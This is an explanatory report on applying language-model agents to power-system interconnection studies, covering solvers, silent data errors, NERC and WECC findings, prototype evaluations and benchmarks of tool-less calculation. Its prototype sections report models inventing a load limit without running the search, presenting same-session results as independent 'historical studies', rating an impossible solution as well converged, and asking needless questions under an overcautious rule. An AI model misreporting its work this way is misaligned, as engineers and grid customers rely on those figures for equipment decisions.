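# Language models in power-system engineering: reliability, human review and accountability

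## Grid studies, the software that runs them, and how errors reach equipment

Before a power plant, a factory or a data center connects to an electricity grid, engineers calculate how it will affect the grid and everything already connected to it. They use a network model, a data file that describes the grid's lines, transformers, generators and loads, and run it in established software called a solver. Solvers include PSS/E, a commercial package common among utilities, and free programs such as pandapower and OpenDSS. The results determine which circuit breakers a substation needs, how its protective relays are set, whether a line needs rebuilding and whether the new facility may connect.

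The process is slow. Shamseldein (2026) reports in *Grid-Mind* that the US backlog in 2023 was more than 2,600 GW of generation and storage, and that the mean study time had risen from 2.1 to 5.0 years. In some regions, over 80% of applicants drop out. Part of the study time is waiting, but much of it is manual work. Etingov and Biswas (2026) list the tasks in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*: preparing a case for every scenario, configuring the simulations, choosing the disturbances, extracting results, and writing the report.

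### One connection request, step by step

Take a developer who wants to connect a 100 MW battery at a 138 kV substation. (The battery and its numbers are invented. The limits and thresholds that carry a source's name are real.)

The application arrives as forms, diagrams, manufacturers' data sheets and computer models of the battery's controls. It states how much power the battery can deliver, the impedance of its transformers, and the make and firmware of its inverters. An engineer first checks that nothing is missing and that the numbers are plausible. Mistakes in units alone can cause serious errors. Grid software expresses most quantities in per-unit values, which are fractions of a chosen base. On a 138 kV base, 0.95 per unit means 131.1 kV; on a 100 MVA base, the battery's full output is 1.0. But manufacturers state a transformer's impedance on the transformer's own rating. A 25 MVA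 unit with an impedance of 10% has 0.40 per unit on the 100 MVA base. If someone types in 0.10, the file describes a transformer with a quarter of its real impedance, and the software runs without reporting an error.

Next the engineer adds the battery to a network model that the grid's planners already maintain. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces mandatory reliability standards, describes a power-flow case in *Case Quality Metrics* (2023) as a snapshot of one chosen set of operating conditions. Each case therefore covers only one combination of equipment in service, generation and demand. The battery has to be studied in several cases, because a line with spare capacity in one can overload in another. On a hot evening the battery may discharge 100 MW into a heavily loaded grid, and on a mild spring night it may charge, drawing 100 MW.

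The first calculation is the power flow. It finds the voltage at every bus (a node of the network, roughly one busbar in a substation) and from those voltages the loading of every line. At each bus *i* the solver has to satisfy two equations:

P_i = V_i × Σ_k V_k × [ G_ik cos(θ_i − θ_k) + B_ik sin(θ_i − θ_k) ]

Q_i = V_i × Σ_k V_k × [ G_ik sin(θ_i − θ_k) − B_ik cos(θ_i − θ_k) ]

P and Q are the active and reactive power entering the network at bus *i*, V is the voltage magnitude and θ is the voltage angle. The sum runs over bus *i* and every bus *k* directly connected to it. G and B are the real and imaginary parts of the admittance matrix, a table that the software builds from the impedances in the network model. The engineer supplies two of the four quantities at each bus, and the solver finds the other two. The engineer supplies P and Q for a load, and P and V for a generator that holds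 its own voltage. One reference bus has a fixed V and θ, and it supplies or absorbs whatever power is needed to balance the network.

Because the equations are nonlinear, the solver starts with a guess, such as every voltage at 1.0 per unit and every angle at zero, and corrects it. It calculates how far the power at each bus is from its target, adjusts the voltages, and tries again. The solver has converged when the largest mismatch falls below a set tolerance, a fraction of a megawatt. Failure to converge may mean that the real grid could not carry that load, but it may also result from a poor starting guess or a bad entry. NERC warns, for example, that a transformer whose voltage band is too narrow for its tap steps can leave the solver with no solution to find. Convergence means only that the voltages fit the equations for the grid described in the file, and that description may contain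 errors.

The engineer then compares the results with limits. In Grid-Mind, Shamseldein's experimental system for automating connection studies, a plant passes this stage if every voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit and no line or transformer exceeds its continuous rating.

Contingency analysis repeats the power flow with equipment out of service, one element at a time in the N-1 version. Suppose two identical lines leave the substation, each rated for 150 MVA continuously and 165 MVA in an emergency, and together they export 100 MW before the battery is connected. With the battery discharging, they export 200 MW, or 100 MW each, which is within their continuous ratings. If one line goes out of service, the other carries all 200 MW, about 121% of its emergency rating. For contingency analysis, Grid-Mind widens the voltage limits to 0.90–1.10 per unit and rejects a plant that causes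 a failure the grid did not have before. By default, it does not reject a plant for making an existing failure worse, but planners can turn on a stricter test that does.

A short-circuit study calculates the current that flows during a fault, when a conductor touches the earth or another conductor. For the simplest kind, a fault across all three phases, the formula in per unit is I = V / Z, where V is the voltage just before the fault and Z is the impedance of the whole grid as seen from the fault. A breaker has to interrupt that current. Suppose the existing grid would feed 39.7 kA into a fault at the substation, whose breakers can interrupt 40 kA. Inverters limit their current electronically, in this example to 1.2 times the normal maximum, so the battery adds only about 0.5 kA. The total is then 40.2 kA, more than the breakers can interrupt. Adding the two currents slightly overestimates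 the total because they do not peak at quite the same instant. Grid-Mind's four stages do not include this breaker check, so its approval covers less than a full connection study does.

All of this is a still picture. The dynamic study simulates the seconds after a disturbance. For a conventional generator its core is Newton's law applied to a rotating shaft:

(2H / ω₀) × d²δ/dt² = P_m − P_e

H is the machine's inertia constant in seconds, ω₀ the grid's normal frequency in radians per second, δ the rotor's angle, P_m the mechanical power going in and P_e the electrical power coming out. During a nearby fault, P_e collapses and the rotor speeds up. If the breakers clear the fault too late, the machine falls out of step with the rest of the grid. A battery has no rotor, so its behavior in those seconds depends on the software and settings of its inverters, and the study can only be as accurate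 as the owner's model of them.

Grid-Mind's version of the test applies a fault of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the connection point, simulates ten seconds, and passes the plant if the generators stay synchronized. Some inverter problems show up only in an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, which follows the voltage waveform in very small time steps. EMT simulation is laborious, so planners often screen first with the short-circuit ratio, which is the grid's fault level at the bus divided by the plant's rating. Shamseldein sets the minimum ratio at 3, so a 100 MW battery needs a fault level of at least 300 MVA. Grid-Mind estimates the fault level from a single entry of the admittance matrix, which treats every neighboring bus as an unlimited source and so tends to overestimate the grid's strength. Shamseldein wants a proper short-circuit study to replace this estimate before anyone approves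 a real plant.

The battery has now failed both checks, on the line and on the breakers. The engineer looks for a reinforcement, which could be larger breakers, a rebuilt line, or a cheaper scheme that cuts the battery's output as soon as one line trips. Each remedy changes the network model, so the engineer reruns the affected studies. A report then sets out the assumptions, the results and the required works. The last step is sign-off, in which a named person formally records that they accept the study for use. In many cases, sign-off carries legal duties.

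### Language models and agents

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train it first on an enormous body of writing and code, then on examples and graded attempts that teach it to follow instructions. It produces an answer piece by piece. It can read the battery's application, explain the equations above or write a script that runs pandapower. It can also write that a voltage is 0.97 per unit when no power flow produced that figure, because the number is a plausible continuation of the text.

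An agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, reads the results and chooses its next step. In Grid-Mind, a fixed program first checks whether the request lacks a required input, such as the type of plant. The language model then receives the request with a list of eleven tools and picks one. The software runs the tool, the result goes back into the model's input, and the loop repeats for up to five rounds. Etingov and Biswas, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gave their agents 21 functions of PSS/E. From a single three-sentence request in plain English, an agent ran a dynamic study on a Texas test system, in which it recorded ten generators, simulated ten seconds, applied a fault at second 5, cleared it at 5.3 and exported the results. PSS/E computed every voltage and frequency, while the agent chose the functions and filled in their arguments. If the agent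 had entered a wrong bus number, the exported file would have looked just as tidy.

### From a wrong number to a physical fault

Some mistakes stop a study from running. NERC notes that a dynamic simulation will not start if the network model has a generator producing even slightly more than its stated maximum. Other mistakes, called silent errors, let the software run normally and produce a plausible result, and nothing in the software prevents them from reaching the substation.

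How long an error stays hidden once it reaches equipment depends on the equipment. Control-room staff usually notice an overloaded line in daily operation and cut the battery's output, and the developer loses income. If they miss it, the conductor heats, sags and may flash over to a tree, and its load moves to the neighboring lines. An underrated breaker opens and closes normally for years, until a fault near its terminals drives more current through it than it can interrupt. The breaker may then be destroyed, and breakers further away have to clear the fault, which takes longer and disconnects more customers. A needless reinforcement may never be discovered. If the engineer had typed the wrong transformer impedance from the example above, the study would have overstated the fault current beyond that transformer, and someone would have paid for bigger breakers than necessary. Those breakers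 would have worked properly, so their operation would not have revealed the error.

A relay measures current and voltage and signals a breaker to open. Engineers derive its settings largely from the short-circuit study. A relay that is set too sensitively can disconnect a healthy line, while one that is not sensitive enough can miss a distant fault or react late.

WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, found in its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) that 4.55% of protection operations went wrong in 2024, the lowest share in five years. Incorrect settings caused 41% of these misoperations, or 88 cases, up from 55 the year before. Human error accounted for 57% in total, including incorrect settings, logic and design errors, and mistakes that staff left behind after working on the equipment. The misoperation with the highest impact score in the five years to 2024 occurred when an incorrect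 setting made a 345 kV transformer breaker open too slowly during a fault. WECC suspects that unfamiliar new digital relays and the loss of experienced staff caused the rise in incorrect settings.

The 4.55% figure is based on occasions when protection operated or should have, so it includes a wrong setting only when something on the grid tests it. The share of relays that now have a wrong setting could be higher or lower.

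### Plant models that did not match the plants

The data that go into studies have a worse record. NERC's 2023 assessment ran plausibility checks on the network models of the three large North American grids. Such checks can't detect values that are plausible but wrong. Most checks flagged fewer than 5% of records, but several checks on dynamic data in the eastern grid stayed above that level with no noticeable improvement. Raw counts of flags need careful interpretation. WECC counted 7,692 flags in one western network model in January 2023, but 4,063 of them were for missing balancing-area labels, while 158 were for generators with no dynamic model.

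NERC looked into that for inverter-based resources, the plants that connect through power electronics: solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines. It asked owners for the settings actually installed in the field and compared these with the owners' own model files and with the grid-wide models that planners use. NERC (2025) reported the agreement for 150 plants:

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Field and grid-wide model | Owner's file and grid-wide model |
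|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% | 84% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% | 70% |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 42% | 35% | 68% |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40% | 33% | 70% |
| Voltage below which ride-through control starts | 38% | 27% | 69% |
| Voltage above which ride-through control starts | 52% | 37% | 66% |

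Ride-through means staying connected and useful while the voltage is abnormal. For the low-voltage ride-through threshold, the model data that owners entered in NERC's worksheet matched their own model files at 93% of plants, but the field settings matched those files at only 38%. A reviewer who compared only the documents would have passed most of the plants and missed the mismatches with the field settings.

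The owners reported the field values themselves, and NERC did not measure them. Many owners needed the manufacturer or a consultant to fill in the worksheet, so some mismatches may be survey errors. Even that would be a concern, because the same owners supply the models for connection studies. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7% of them submit both the standard and the manufacturer-specific model that federal rules call for.

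On 9 May 2021, a fault occurred near Odessa, Texas, and the protection cleared it normally. Solar plants up to 200 miles away still cut their output by more than 1,100 MW, according to NERC's *May/June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*. Planners routinely study the loss of one large power station, but here many separate plants reacted to the same brief dip in voltage. A study shows this combined response only if its plant models include the controls and trip settings that caused it.

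Odessa was one of a series of events. On 20 May 2025 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three levels, reserved for actions it considers essential. In *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), it counted more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in major events since 2016. Planning studies had predicted none of these events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards, even though it knew what had happened and where. NERC urged grid planners to publish detailed performance requirements, demand evidence that a model matches the product, and review the plants already running. It urged owners to keep their models consistent with their plants and to watch for firmware updates that reset controls to factory values. Recipients had to reply by 18 August 2025, but they faced no penalty for declining to act.

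Firmware resets were again among the causes of four western disturbances in 2024, along with poorly tuned controls and overly cautious protection settings, according to the April *IBRWG Update* (2026) from ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid. The equipment could have ridden through more than its settings allowed. Texas had a milder 2025, with no event above 500 MW in ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). The federal regulator, FERC, had ordered binding standards on data sharing and model validation for these plants, according to the Federal Register (2026). In February 2026 it approved two standards on model verification and validation, which ERCOT listed in its July update. Large consumers pose the same difficulty. About 1,500 MW of data centers disconnected from the grid at once in 2024 after a line fault, and NERC said that current models do not represent such loads accurately,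 the American Public Power Association reported.

None of these figures is an error rate for manual studies. WECC counted relay operations, and NERC counted mismatched settings and lost megawatts. Neither had a second team redo a sample of finished connection studies from scratch to see how many had reached the wrong decision. An error rate can't be calculated from the mismatches either, because a wrong trip setting may reverse the verdict on a 100 MW battery but a wrong frequency setting may not change it. To show that an agent errs less often than an engineer, somebody would have to give both the same requests and check their answers against the built plant rather than against the model files they both start from, which are often wrong.

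## Which engineering tasks can be handed to a language model

A utility can give an agent one job in a connection study or all of them, from application to report. The jobs fall into five kinds, and errors are much easier to notice in some kinds than in others. The examples in the table again use the invented 100 MW battery.

| Work | What a wrong output looks like | How easily it shows |
|---|---|---|
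| Reading and checking documents | The agent copies the impedance of a different transformer from the data sheet, or overlooks that the land lease ends before construction | Anyone who opens the cited page sees the wrong value. An overlooked defect has no citation to follow |
| Building or editing a network model | The battery sits at the neighboring bus, or its transformer impedance is on the wrong base | Hardly at all: the file loads and the power flow converges |
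| Choosing and running studies | The agent studies the battery discharging but never charging, or takes the wrong line out of service | A missing study shows up against a checklist. A study of the wrong grid state looks like any other |
| Interpreting results | The agent calls the overload on the remaining line an old problem that the battery did not cause | It shows if the reader compares the results with and without the battery |
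| Drafting the report | The text gives a loading of 112% where the solver found 121%, or omits an assumption | The wrong figure shows up against the solver's output. The omission is harder to spot |

Edits to the network model carry the most risk. Every later study starts from the edited file, so one wrong impedance affects the power flow, the short-circuit study and the report, and comparing the three won't reveal the error. Documents and report text are easier to hand over, because a reviewer can usually check them against a page of the application or a results file.

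### Reading rules and applications

Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, tested document work with 45 questions on British grid regulation, whose answers were in 27 documents totalling 6,347 pages. The systems tested included the Grid Ontology, a product of their own company, Grid Agents, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which could search the same documents as files. Both ran on the same language model.

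Both agents answered all 45 questions correctly, but the Grid Ontology cited the right evidence more often than Claude Code. Huang and colleagues knew in advance where each answer was, and they accepted a citation if it overlapped that passage or figure or was within a page of it. By this measure, the Grid Ontology cited the right evidence at a rate of 0.967 and Claude Code at 0.856. The Grid Ontology cited at least one right passage for 44 of the 45 questions, and Claude Code did so for 40.

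When asked what share of electricity the British government is aiming to make carbon-free by 2030, both agents correctly answered 95%. The Grid Ontology cited the page of the regulator's decision document with that figure, while Claude Code cited nothing. An engineer relying on Claude Code's answer to defend a decision against an applicant's appeal would have to find the passage themselves. The gap between the agents was widest, at 1.000 against 0.625, on questions whose answer was a number from a single passage.

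Good citations don't guarantee a right answer either. A simpler pipeline searched the documents once and gave the eight best results to the same model. It cited the right evidence more often than Claude Code, at 0.922, but got only 40 of the 45 answers right.

Grid Agents produced the questions, graded the answers and built the winning system, and a gap of four questions is small. The questions are also easier than real work because every one had an answer somewhere in the files. A language model wrote each question from a sampled passage or figure, and Huang and colleagues discarded any that the evidence did not support. Someone reviewing a connection application often has to notice missing information. The closest evidence on that task comes from a separate test on company annual reports, in which 51 of 100 questions had no answer in the documents. The Grid Ontology correctly declined to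 answer 45 of them.

Contracts are harder for a language model to cite well. In a test on commercial agreements, Claude Code answered a question about a renewal term but cited only the first 149 characters of a 605-character clause. The rest made each renewal conditional on yearly approval. A land lease for a battery could contain a similar condition, and a reviewer who read only the cited words would miss it.

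### One agent, from request to results

The agent that Etingov and Biswas connected to PSS/E shows how a language model can run a study. An engineer types a request, such as the one for the Texas fault study. A coordinating agent identifies the type of study and passes the request to a second agent that specializes in PSS/E.

That agent follows a skill, a text file that describes how to do one type of study. The skill lists the required inputs, the order of the steps, the checks to make, what to do when a step fails and how to lay out the results. It also instructs the agent to report missing or inconsistent inputs rather than make up values. Etingov and Biswas keep these procedures in separate files because a model may overlook details in one very long prompt.

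The language model then writes a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a function and its arguments, such as the number of the bus to be faulted. The message goes to a server program that accepts only calls to the approved PSS/E functions. The connection follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking models to software. The researchers built one version with OpenAI's developer kit and another in Claude Code. The Claude Code version also has a command shell for processing results, so the list of approved functions limits the agent's use of PSS/E but not its use of the shell.

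PSS/E solves the power flow and simulates the fault. If a function fails, the server returns the error to the agent. Quality checks then test whether the power flow solved, whether the data are complete, and whether the simulated signals show numerical problems. These checks catch a failed run, but they would not reveal that the engineer had asked for a longer fault than intended.

The agent then inspected the columns of the exported file and wrote a Python script to plot them. It converted frequency from per unit to hertz, following an instruction in the skill. Etingov and Biswas leave automated reporting and contingency analysis to future work, so an engineer using this system would still have to write the connection report and arrange the N-1 study.

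They also gave the agent a task that could help with the plant models that did not match NERC's field data. The task is to feed the voltage and frequency recorded at a plant during a real disturbance into the plant's computer model. If the model is good, its active and reactive power follow the recorded curves. The agent found the necessary files, ran this comparison with the original and the recalibrated model, and plotted both. Finding better parameters is also future work.

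Both versions completed their tasks, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4.6. Etingov and Biswas did not repeat the runs systematically, so their results show that such a chain can work but not how often it fails.

### Other prototypes and the errors they made

Three other systems come with more numbers, all from small public test grids. Their errors fall in different parts of the work.

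#### Editing the network model

A series of edits is difficult because the second change must not undo the first. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 100 conversations of three requests each: solve a case, change it, then change it again. The agent writes Python scripts for ANDES, a free solver. The conversations covered four cases, the largest with 39 buses.

A general OpenAI model without any help passed none of the conversations, because none of its scripts ran. After extra training on ANDES examples, it passed 58%. Its pass rate fell as the changes accumulated, from 85% of first requests to 66% of third requests. The trained model gave wrong or missing results for 81 requests, but only 69 scripts failed to run. At least a dozen scripts therefore had silent errors, meaning that they ran normally but gave wrong or incomplete results.

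A third version received pages from the ANDES manual, worked examples and a list of the equipment names in the case. It passed all 100 conversations, partly because PFAgent handles certain recognized requests with ordinary code that bypasses the language model and fills in a script template.

She and colleagues then made a harder set of 164 conversations. The agent's pass rate was 61%, and it rose to 100% after they added rules based on the failures. Because they reran the same 164 conversations, the 100% does not show how the agent would handle new requests. The 61% probably understates the agent's ability, because nearly all the failures were in contingency tasks where its code was correct in meaning but did not match the form that the grading rules required.

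#### Choosing the study

Shamseldein tested Grid-Mind on the IEEE 118-bus case, a public grid model that researchers often use to compare methods. Using DeepSeek-V3, the agent chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, in 42 of 50 scripted scenarios (84%). In the scenarios where Shamseldein scored extraction, it made no mistakes in extracting the bus, the megawatts and the plant type.

Grid-Mind got only five of eight complete requests for a new load right, although these should have been the easiest. Shamseldein attributes most such errors to a cautious rule that made the agent ask for details it did not need. An unnecessary question wastes time, but the failure is visible and does not lead to a wrong study. In a second set of 56 conversations, 49 passed. Neither score measures whether Grid-Mind's approvals and rejections match those of an engineer who studied the same request. The link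 to PSS/E is still a placeholder, so a utility could not yet run Grid-Mind on that software.

Grid-Mind can also search for the largest plant that a bus can accept. It runs the whole assessment at the middle of a range, keeps the half that contains the limit, and repeats. Eight or nine rounds narrow a range of 0 to 500 MW to about 1 MW. This repetitive work suits automation, and ordinary code does the searching.

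Two errors from Grid-Mind's development would be especially harmful in a report. When a model was asked how much load one bus could take, it answered about 127 MW without running the search, which gives 3.9 MW. In other conversations, the model described results from earlier in the same session as "historical studies", so a reader would have mistaken one simulation for independent confirmation of another.

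#### Interpreting the results

Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind is a different system from the hyphenated Grid-Mind. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connected six OpenAI and Anthropic models to pandapower. All six found the cheapest mix of generation within the grid's limits for the 118-bus case. When asked for the five most critical outages, five models listed the same five lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165%.

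Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' design and training, and they had no reference answer for the ranking. Deciding which outage matters most is partly a matter of judgment, but the highest overload on a given grid state has one correct value. If GPT-5 Mini's figure of 165% was right, the other five models missed the worst case. Otherwise, GPT-5 Mini either reported a false figure or solved a different grid state. A planner who received only one of the six answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

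In an example run on the same case, GridMind reported 4,242 MW of load but only 3,868.4 MW of generation, which is impossible in a solved power flow with no outside supply. The model's output noted the 373.6 MW gap and listed several possible causes, but still rated the convergence as good. The solution was probably sound. The software counted 53 generators, while the test case has 54, and pandapower stores the generator at the reference bus separately. Leaving that generator out of the total would cause this kind of shortfall.

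The second puzzle was that the busiest line carried only 3.97% of its limit. The model concluded that the system was lightly loaded. More likely, the file contains placeholder ratings far above those of real lines, in which case the low loading does not indicate spare capacity. The low loading is also hard to reconcile with a 137% overload after a single outage. The arithmetic may have been correct in both cases, but the reader needed to know how the software and the test case were built.

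#### Designing a remedy

A design can solve the technical problem and still be a poor choice. Huang and colleagues had their agent plan reinforcements for five projects on test grids of 30 to 2,000 buses. The agent first worked alone, then with an optimizer that searches a priced catalog for the cheapest combination of reinforcements. An independent contingency analysis confirmed that both approaches cleared every overload the projects caused.

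For a 700 MW project on the 118-bus case, the agent's own designs cost an average of $395 million, compared with $166 million for designs made with the optimizer. Across the five projects, the optimizer reduced costs by between 33% and 67%. A reviewer who checked only for overloads would have approved the expensive designs. Customers or the developer would then have paid for unnecessary works, and no fault or alarm would have revealed the waste.

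### What utilities and grid operators use

The tools grid operators use do narrower work than these prototypes. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, uses HyperQ to help staff review large volumes of data in connection applications. Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, supplies the tool. PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), gives an example in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. HyperQ assesses proof of site control, which is evidence that a developer has the right to use the land (typically a deed, a lease or an option to buy), and identifies possible deficiencies.

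Khan writes that PJM is not talking about operating the grid autonomously and that operators' discretion matters more than ever. He says the benefit is that staff have more time for other work. He gives no figures for how many deficiencies HyperQ finds or misses. PJM could measure this by having staff review a sample of applications without seeing the tool's findings and comparing the two lists. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, but PJM may not discover an overlooked defect in a lease until it has studied the project for months.

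Khan describes application review as already in use, but the original plans went further. According to POWER Magazine, Tapestry's tools were also meant to combine PJM's separate grid-modeling databases into one shared platform. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes a multi-year project involving Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, and says applications will take much less time to process. A shared platform would bring AI closer to the network model, where mistakes are harder to see than in a lease.

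Duke Energy, a large utility in the Southeast and Midwest, and the software company Clean Power Research presented a system that manages connection requests and engineering reviews, along with AI that extracts and checks information from the attachments, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Optimizing Interconnection Queues with AI-Augmented Workflow Automation*. Duke also worked with Amazon Web Services to build generative-AI applications that let engineers query data from different parts of the company, for example to assess transformer health or choose sites for small generators and batteries. DISTRIBUTECH's *How Duke Energy used generative AI for DER growth and grid reliability* promises weeks of analysis in minutes but makes no promise about accuracy. Both sources describe trade-show sessions in which Duke appeared with its supplier. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power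 onto the grid faster* reports that Duke and PJM are having success with AI in parts of the connection process.

The word AI covers different technologies here. Duke's project with Amazon uses generative AI, which includes language models. Khan calls HyperQ an AI tool without naming the type of model. Leases and deeds suit a language model, so HyperQ may use one, but this is an inference. Duke's attachment reader is also described only as AI, which could mean a language model or older software for recognizing text in forms.

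Much of the work in power-system studies can be automated without a language model. In 2024 MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, was adopting SUGAR, a solver-based program from the company Pearl Street. pv magazine USA's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024) lists automated analysis, mitigation and cost allocation among SUGAR's intended functions. When the procedure is fixed and the inputs are in the right format, ordinary software can carry it out the same way every time. A language model becomes useful when the request arrives in free text or the next step depends on an unexpected result.

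Other projects use machine learning in a broader sense. Walton (2026) reported on 3 December in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. The US energy department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to speed up connection studies (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

Some machine-learning models for power grids are trained on numbers instead of text. Etingov and Biswas mention GridFM, a concept for models that learn from many grids and could then help with power-flow calculations. Such a model might predict a voltage of 0.96 per unit where the solver would calculate 0.94. An engineer can measure such errors by running the solver on a sample of cases. A language model can make a different kind of mistake, such as selecting the wrong bus and then obtaining an accurate voltage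 for it.

### Confidential data and locally run models

These prototypes used public or synthetic grids, so their data could be sent over the internet to a commercial provider's language model. A utility has less freedom to send its data out. An attacker could use its network model to choose which lines and substations to hit. Inverter manufacturers often supply detailed models of their controls only under secrecy agreements. US grid planners commonly treat network models as critical energy infrastructure information, a category that FERC protects from public release, and share them only with people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. That agreement may not allow the utility to share the data with the company that hosts the language model.

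Grid data can reach the language model's provider even if the solver runs in-house, because every tool result goes back to the model. For example, if the agent retrieves a list of overloaded lines from PSS/E on a utility's own computer, the lines' names and loadings go to the provider. A programmer can reduce the exposure by having the tools return short summaries or code names for the buses. That makes the agent's work harder, since the model can't detect an implausible rating in data it never receives.

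A utility can instead run a model on its own machines. This requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has released for download. Etingov and Biswas used hosted models for their research because these were quick to set up and strong at reasoning and writing code, but they suggest that local models may be preferable for real utility work. With a local model, the utility keeps control of its data, can work offline and does not depend on an outside supplier. It can also keep the same version of the model, whereas a provider may withdraw a hosted one. An engineer who has to explain a disputed study two years later can then rerun it with the model used to prepare it.

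A utility that runs an open-weight model itself needs hardware and staff to maintain it, and may get weaker performance on complex engineering tasks. When Huang and colleagues tested models without tools, the best open-weight model scored 21.4% and the best proprietary model 40.8%, though a utility would normally give either model a solver.

A utility can use different arrangements for different tasks. Grid codes and published standards are public, so a hosted model can answer questions about them without receiving confidential data. Connection applications contain developers' commercial information, so using a hosted model for them requires a contract that covers the provider. For work on the network model, the safest course is to keep the language model on the same closed system as the solver.

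## Whether the model or a solver computes the numbers

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 sol scored 40.8% on the power-system tasks of Huang and colleagues without tools, when it had to work out every voltage and line loading itself. It scored 99.4% on the same tasks inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, where it could write and run programs.

Most of that gap comes down to numerical correctness. An answer is numerically correct if it agrees, within a stated tolerance, with the value that a reliable solver computes for the same grid state:

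|x − x_ref| / |x_ref| ≤ ε

Here x is the reported value, x_ref is the solver's value and ε is the tolerance. The definition takes the network model as given, so a numerically correct result can still be wrong for the real equipment.

The choice of tolerance matters because most voltages are close to 1.0 per unit, so even a guess of 1.0 is often within 5%. If the voltage at a bus is 0.94 per unit, just below the lower limit of 0.95, an answer of 0.955 is off by only 1.6% but wrongly shows the bus as within the limit.

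### Calculating without tools

The Gauss-Seidel method, one of the oldest ways to solve a power flow, updates one bus at a time:

V_i (new) = (1 / Y_ii) × [ (P_i − jQ_i) / V_i* − Σ_k Y_ik V_k ]

V is now a complex number giving the voltage's magnitude and angle, and V* is its complex conjugate. Y is the admittance matrix, and the sum runs over all buses other than *i*. The solver updates the voltage at each bus in turn and repeats the process until the voltages barely change. A language model without tools has to do each of these complex multiplications itself, and an error in the last round directly affects the answer.

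*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested whether three language models could compute power flow on a grid of only three buses. Each of the 50 cases asked for the active or reactive power at the reference bus. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, using a prompt written like a textbook problem. Its answers were within 5% of the correct value in 54% of cases and within 1% in only 10%. In 22% of cases, it was off by more than 20% or gave no usable number.

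Changing the prompt format did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried four formats, including a textbook style, a numbered procedure, and structured data with a required table of every iteration. On the first 50 cases, the structured format cut the share of Gemini's answers within 5% of the correct value from 54% to 22%. On 100 fresh cases, Gemini's share fell to 18% with the textbook style and was highest, at 53%, with the numbered procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 37% or 38% whatever the format. With the numbered procedure, its answers to every reactive-power question in the first set were off by more than 20%.

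In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) tested a wider range of work. They wrote 200 questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories, and gave them to ten models that had no access to tools. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed on almost 98%. The models got 39.35% right overall.

They did worst on three kinds of question that a solver or a data file could settle:

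- Numerical questions asked for an electrical quantity or the best engineering decision. The models got 31% right, with a tolerance of 2% for calculated quantities.
- Topology questions asked, for example, which buses connect directly to bus 4. They got 30% right.
- Constraint questions asked which voltages, line loadings or generator outputs broke their limits. They got 21.75% right.

The other two categories test whether a model notices a false assumption or missing information, and the models did better on them. Constraint questions are hard partly because the whole list of violations has to be right. An answer fails if it misses or invents a violation or names the wrong component, and a small error in one voltage can cause any of these mistakes.

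GPT-5.4 scored highest of the ten models, with 73.5% overall. It scored 60% on numerical questions, 70% on topology questions and 62.5% on constraint questions, which took it a median of 193 seconds each. A solver is much faster, taking about 0.02 seconds for one power flow according to *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026).

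The 39.35% average is weak evidence of how well the models a utility would choose today would perform. Seven of the ten models were open-weight with 27 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Chen and colleagues ran their tests in January 2026, when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had already been superseded. They also included the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was off by more than 20% in at least nine cases out of ten. Newer models can calculate small power flows without tools, but Huang and colleagues could not verify any model's work without tools on a network of more than 39 buses.

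Language models' errors grow with the size of the network and may not be apparent from the voltages. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the data of four standard grids and asked for the complete solution. On the 118-bus case, the models' voltages were off by an average of less than 0.01 per unit, which looks small, but their line flows were off by an average of 54 to 99 MW.

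Both results are possible at once because the active power on a line depends mainly on the difference in voltage angle between its ends. On a line with a reactance of 0.05 per unit, a one-degree error in that difference changes the flow by about 35 MW. The reported power flowing into and out of a bus also differed by 61 to 95 MW on average, although physical law requires the two to be equal.

Memorization may explain why such answers look plausible. According to *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026), a model that recognizes something like a standard grid tends to return values that resemble a valid solution. Models given extra training on the task still made larger errors on outage cases that the training had not covered. Rojas and colleagues randomly varied the loads and generator settings so that a memorized solution would not help.

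### The same models with a solver

When Rojas and colleagues let the three models call pandapower, the average flow error on the 118-bus case fell to about 0.002 MW. A small error was expected because pandapower also supplied the reference values, but the result does show that the models reported its output accurately.

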